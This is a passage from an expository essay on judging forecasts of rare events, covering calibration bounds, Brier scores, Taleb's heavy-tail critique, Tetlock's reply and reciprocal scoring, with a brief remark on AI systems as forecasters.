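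The guarantee is of little use for rare outcomes until the number of forecasts is very large. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) proves that the expected total error over T forecasts can be kept from growing faster than about T^0.663, slightly better than the classic T^0.667. The average error per forecast then shrinks like T^(−0.337). Ignoring constant factors, reducing it to 0.001 takes about 800 million forecasts. For 1-in-1,000 events, a system that always states zero already has an average error of 0.001.

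A forecaster who knows little about a rare event would do better to copy its past frequency. Developers often do something similar when they adjust a system's probabilities to match how often its past predictions came true. This is worthwhile, but the resulting calibration shows that the adjustment worked, not that the system can identify which banks are in danger.

The ignorant forecaster can't sort the events. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with weather that alternates daily between rain and no rain. A forecaster who states 50% every day is calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who correctly states 100% and 0% on alternate days scores 0. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. For rare outcomes, the log score and the AUC are usually more revealing.

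Foster and Hart also give a way to repair calibration without losing expertise. It replaces each forecast with the frequency of events on earlier occasions when the forecaster stated the same number. In the long run, this improves the Brier score by at least as much as miscalibration had worsened it, but rare events require a very large number of forecasts. A correctly stated 0.1% would be replaced with 0% until the first event, which takes about 1,000 forecasts on average.

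### How likely and how bad

A forecaster might rank events well and state accurate probabilities but still be a poor guide to the harm. The trader and writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb argues that a yes/no forecast concerns only whether an outcome passes some threshold, while the damage depends on how far past it the outcome goes. He adds that in wars, pandemics and market crashes, outcomes can go so far past the threshold that most of the expected damage comes from the extremes.

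*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) describes a trader who predicts that the market will go up but bets that it will go down. His prediction and his bet are consistent because he thinks a rise is more likely but a fall, if it comes, could be enormous.

The mathematics is short. If P(x) is the probability of a loss greater than x, the expected loss from events beyond a threshold K is:

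K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, from x = K upwards

The first term is the probability of passing the threshold times the loss at the threshold, and the second is the expected loss in excess of the threshold. Suppose a bank has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing more than $1 billion, so the first term is $1 million. Suppose also that P(x), the probability of losing more than x, falls in proportion to x^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. The second term is then $0.5 million if α = 3, about $6.7 million if α = 1.15, and infinite if α is 1 or below. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 is correct in all three cases, even though the expected losses differ.

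Taleb and others called Philip Tetlock's research programme, which identified the superforecasters, a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the programme never aimed to estimate extreme risks. The US intelligence community wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers deliberately chose events with chances between 10% and 90%.

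They also argue that any policy on extreme risks needs probabilities, stated or not. Society can't take precautions against every imaginable disaster, so someone has to judge which ones are too improbable to prepare for. Forecasters can improve that judgment and leave policymakers to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. In an illustration based roughly on tournament results, superforecasters would raise false alarms in 50% of harmless cases to catch 84% of real threats, while ordinary forecasters would raise them in 67% to catch the same share. But Tetlock and his co-authors concede that this advantage may shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody has tested where this happens.

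Taleb did not accept that the two approaches complement each other. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied that small errors in a probability can correspond to unlimited errors in the size of the loss. In the example above, if α were 0.5, a tenfold error in the probability would mean a hundredfold error in the corresponding loss. They put the α of pandemics and wars below 1, and asked for proof that refining the estimated chance of a conflict from 15% to 17% has ever helped anyone make a decision.

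Taleb is right that we can learn little about expected harm from one yes/no forecast when the tail is heavy. The second term of the formula, though, is a sum of yes/no probabilities at higher thresholds, so a forecaster who got all of them right would also get the expected loss right. But those thresholds have to go very high. With α = 1.15, half of the second term comes from losses above $100 billion, which have a chance of about 1 in 200,000. Nobody can check probabilities that small by counting, and scores for whole distributions have the same trouble with tails. Real losses have a ceiling, such as everything the bank owes or the population of the world, which keeps the expected loss finite, but the ceiling may be so high that the expected loss depends mostly on events nobody has seen.

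Tetlock's argument that decisions rest on unstated probabilities is also strong, because avoiding numbers makes extreme claims harder to challenge. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block anything by claiming it might cause a large enough disaster. The paper answers that people's stated probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer doesn't apply to a stated probability of 1 in a billion, and someone has to judge whether such a number means anything.

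### Scoring against other forecasters

If a question won't resolve for decades, an evaluator can still compare a forecast with the judgments of other skilled forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide good forecasters into separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. They pay more for closer predictions. The results are available immediately, and the method works even for questions that can never resolve, such as how many people would have died under a different policy.

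Asking forecasters to predict each other's opinions can produce good forecasts. Forecasters who can't communicate need an answer to converge on, and *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the most accurate answer serves this purpose if everyone expects the others to strive for accuracy. But they could also converge on a less accurate answer. In Karger and colleagues' example, three people estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all guess zero without thinking, all take 100 million from a quick search, or all reach 500 million after careful work. In each case, they agree and collect the prize. Only the third outcome is stable if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the careful work and that careful workers reach the same answer.

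The main experiment randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. In early June 2021, they answered ten questions about quantities such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather on 30 June. The first group competed for prizes based on accuracy, the second for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a random draw. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale.

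| Basis of the prizes | Error of the median forecast | Error over five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring by accuracy on the first measure and slightly worse on the second (p = 0.03). It did better than the random draw on both. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder on ordinary questions. None of the questions was about a rare event, and all resolved within a month.

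In a second study, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how 13 US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams reached similar estimates, and Karger and colleagues argue that their recommendations look right in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under different policies, and two teams can agree on a wrong answer.

The central objection to reciprocal scoring is that forecasters who all make the same mistake get excellent scores. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 but expects everyone else to say 1 in 100. She can expect a better score if she also says 1 in 100.

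Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong track records are unlikely to share a bias, so nobody gains by assuming one. But forecasters build those records on questions with chances between 10% and 90%, so the records don't show that they can tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. For knowledge that only one person has, Karger and colleagues propose large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. This assumes that they search independently.

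Both answers are weaker for AI systems. Two copies of one model would agree closely because they share all their mistakes, and models from different companies may share many if they learned from similar text, so an evaluator would need a panel that includes people or very different systems. The usual squared distance is also unsuitable because it barely separates 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. The distance between the logarithms of the probabilities would work better.

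*Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends treating agreement between forecasters as a "silver standard". It suggests pairing every long-range question that will eventually resolve with a reciprocal question, in which forecasters predict another team's forecast. Forecasters then get feedback within days. Once the long-range question resolves, researchers can check whether those who predicted the other team well also predicted the outcome well, though for a forecast about 2100 that check is decades away.

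Until the outcome is known, a score for matching a panel's forecast depends on who is on the panel. In the 2024 interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger described a study of 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The concerned group put it at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. A forecaster paid to match either group should give that group's figure, whatever they believe themselves. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments, but their estimates barely moved closer together. They also considered which questions, if resolved by 2030, would change their minds. The most useful one was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.
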